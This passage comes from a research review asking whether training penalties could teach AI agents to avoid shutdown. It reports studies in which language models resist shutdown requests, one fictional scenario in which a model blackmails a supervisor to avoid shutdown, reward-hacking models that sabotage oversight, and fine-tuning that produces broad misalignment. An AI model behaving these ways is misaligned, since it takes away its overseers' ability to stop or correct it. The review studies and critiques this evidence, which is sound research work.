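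Leike and colleagues also proposed an experiment in which the spread of aversion would be helpful. People could teach an agent in other environments that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad, and the agent should then avoid the button in this grid without further feedback. This requires the same kind of generalization as the consolidation argument, but from one off-switch to another rather than from damage to shutdown. They described this as a research goal and did not test it.

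### Thirteen language models and a maths test

Language models are much closer to the agents that the shutdown argument is about, because they can read a shutdown notice and plan around it. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who first reported resistance to shutdown in such models in 2025, later tested thirteen of them. Thorstad describes this work. The models had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

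The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of attempts. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, its rate was 67%. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over every other one.

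Thorstad considers this the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far, but he doubts that it supports broad conclusions. It used a single task in which continuing could do no significant harm, and after the first clarification most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He also finds the original behaviour unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no indication that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

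He also draws on a reply by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who attributed much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions. When they told three leading models that shutdown took precedence and explained how to shut down, resistance disappeared completely. It was also absent when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer system.

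That second result is particularly relevant to whether the models have a general aversion to damage. Being wiped resembles destruction more than an ordinary shutdown does, so an aversion that had spread from damage should have become stronger, but any such aversion was too weak to change the models' behaviour. A weak aversion could still be present, because a clear instruction can outweigh a low value, just as a reward for obedience can. However, the consolidation argument depends on an aversion that outweighs instructions, and the resistance that clearer instructions removed did not outweigh them.

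### Interrupting agents at work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of situations. The method inserts a shutdown request into the record of a task in progress and asks a model to respond. The records came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, two sets of programming and command-line tasks, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents.

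The requests described six situations: a direct order to stop, an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production failure that required the agent's computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, and a text-processing budget that was nearly used up. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from a trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six requests and ten positions in each record.

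Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In another test, they placed forged requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The correct response was to ignore these requests and continue.

| Model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, with check | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, without check | Non-compliance on SWE-chat, with check | Stopped for a forged request |
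|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, failed to comply with requests to stop in 23% of tests when it couldn't check their source and in none when it could. It also almost never stopped for a forged request, so much of its non-compliance may have been caution about instructions from an unknown source. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with most genuine requests but also stopped for most of the forged ones, so a high compliance rate may only show that a model stops for anyone.

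On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the signature, so uncertainty about the source doesn't explain every case. A separate model sorted the reasons the agents gave.

| Stated reason, share of non-compliant responses | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
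| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop but chooses to postpone | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

None of the named reasons is a wish to avoid damage or to keep running for its own sake, though the last two rows could include some such cases. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish why an agent acted as it did. An update can lower the probability of stopping without affecting the explanation that the model writes.

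Differences between the requests provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agents' explanations. With the signature check available, requests that cancelled the task had the lowest non-compliance on all three sources. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a direct order to stop. An agent that resists in order to finish its work has little reason to continue once nobody wants the result, but an agent averse to shutdown itself would still have a reason to resist. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the records to 1.2% near the end, where agents more often claimed to be nearly finished. Terminal-Bench fits this pattern less well, since its rate peaked at 4.5% in the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. This was partly because Qwen, which had most often called the requests suspicious, did so less at later positions.

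The method tests only what a model does after a shutdown request arrives. A model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. In some experiments with fictional scenarios, models have acted to prevent shutdown. Thorstad describes one in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and blackmailed him. This shows that a model can act before a request arrives, but not which part of its training made it do so. Biyani and colleagues add that their models were pursuing goals from their instructions, and that a model with its own goals, learned in training, might resist more. A consolidated aversion would be such a goal.

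### Narrow training that changed behaviour broadly

Research on emergent misalignment provides the clearest evidence that narrow training can have broad effects in language models. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

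Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on incorrect car advice recommended crimes to someone who needed money quickly. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned.

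Wang and colleagues also obtained the effect with reinforcement learning, which makes this result closer to the earlier experiments with agents. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a single number per answer conveys much less information than a set of written examples. The researchers conclude that the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

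To look for such a representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed part of its original training text, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers.

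This resembles the middle steps of the consolidation argument. Training on either insecure code or bad health advice strengthened a feature that also influences answers about money and power, even though the two kinds of data look nothing alike. A pretrained model could have a similar feature for damage, and penalties for collisions, falls and overheating would all affect it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning was broad but varied between test questions. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. When that activity shared more directions between training and test prompts, fine-tuning also shifted it more similarly. This overlap is only analogous to the kernel in a value network, because the kernel is computed from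 gradients and Zhang and colleagues measured activity.

In emergent misalignment, the fine-tuned models learned to produce harmful answers, and their tendency to do so spread. No state acquired a low value that led the model to avoid it, so this isn't the spread of a penalty. In the experiments with a grader, accurate answers earned less reward than inaccurate ones, so training made them less probable, which one could call an aversion to accuracy. But the broader change was a willingness to recommend harm to others, which is very different from avoiding harm to oneself. The 44 test questions covered topics such as health, dangerous activities and power-seeking, but not shutdown.

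In the closest result to a test of shutdown behaviour, Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to exploit loopholes in the rewards for real coding tasks became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more, but did not become broadly misaligned. Rewarding cheating may therefore change how a model responds to supervision, though these models again learned to seek reward rather than to avoid damage.

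The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment from insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The safe advice seemed to restore the model within 40 examples and protect it against further risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

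Answer length is a confound here, like the dark wall that always stands beside lava. An experiment on damage and shutdown would also need to control for confounds. For example, if every penalized event came with an alarm message and the shutdown notice looked like one, the agent might avoid shutdown only because of that resemblance.

### Other explanations for resistance

Even if a model consistently resisted shutdown, that would not show that penalties had caused the resistance, because language models differ from simple game-playing agents in several relevant ways.

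- **Pretraining text.** A language model has read a great deal about people who fear death, and probably stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. It could reproduce this behaviour without ever receiving a penalty. The toxic persona feature makes this more plausible, because the researchers found it with a tool trained on activity from pretraining text. A DQN that starts from random weights has no such source.

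- **Instructions to finish the task.** Almost every test gives the model something to complete, and shutdown prevents it from doing so. The effects of clearer instructions and cancelled tasks both suggest that this explains much of the observed resistance. It is a form of the incentive to protect future reward, which the theorem on shutdown avoidance describes and whose reach Thorstad disputes.

- **Awareness of being tested.** A model that recognizes a test may comply because it expects someone to check, or resist because it takes the shutdown for part of a puzzle. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, the average was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat it rose from 0.43 before the request to 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to records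 of real use. These scores measure what outside judges could recognize, so the tested models may have noticed more or less.

Comparing models that differ only in the penalties they received in later training would control for most of this.

### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies reviewed here trained an agent with penalties for narrow kinds of damage and then measured whether it avoided shutdown. *Broadening the training set for alignment* notes that little work has directly studied how a wider range of training situations affects alignment.

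Cullen and colleagues' grids already have much of what such a study would need, including a button that delays shutdown and separate layouts for testing. Researchers could add several kinds of hazard, make the short and long runs equally rewarding, and check whether agents press the button more often as the variety of penalized hazards grows.

Every run in the grids ends in shutdown without penalty, so training would keep correcting any low value that spread to shutdown from the hazards. For the aversion to have a chance to form, the grids would have to be changed so that most training episodes end in some other way, with only enough shutdowns for the agent to learn what the button does.
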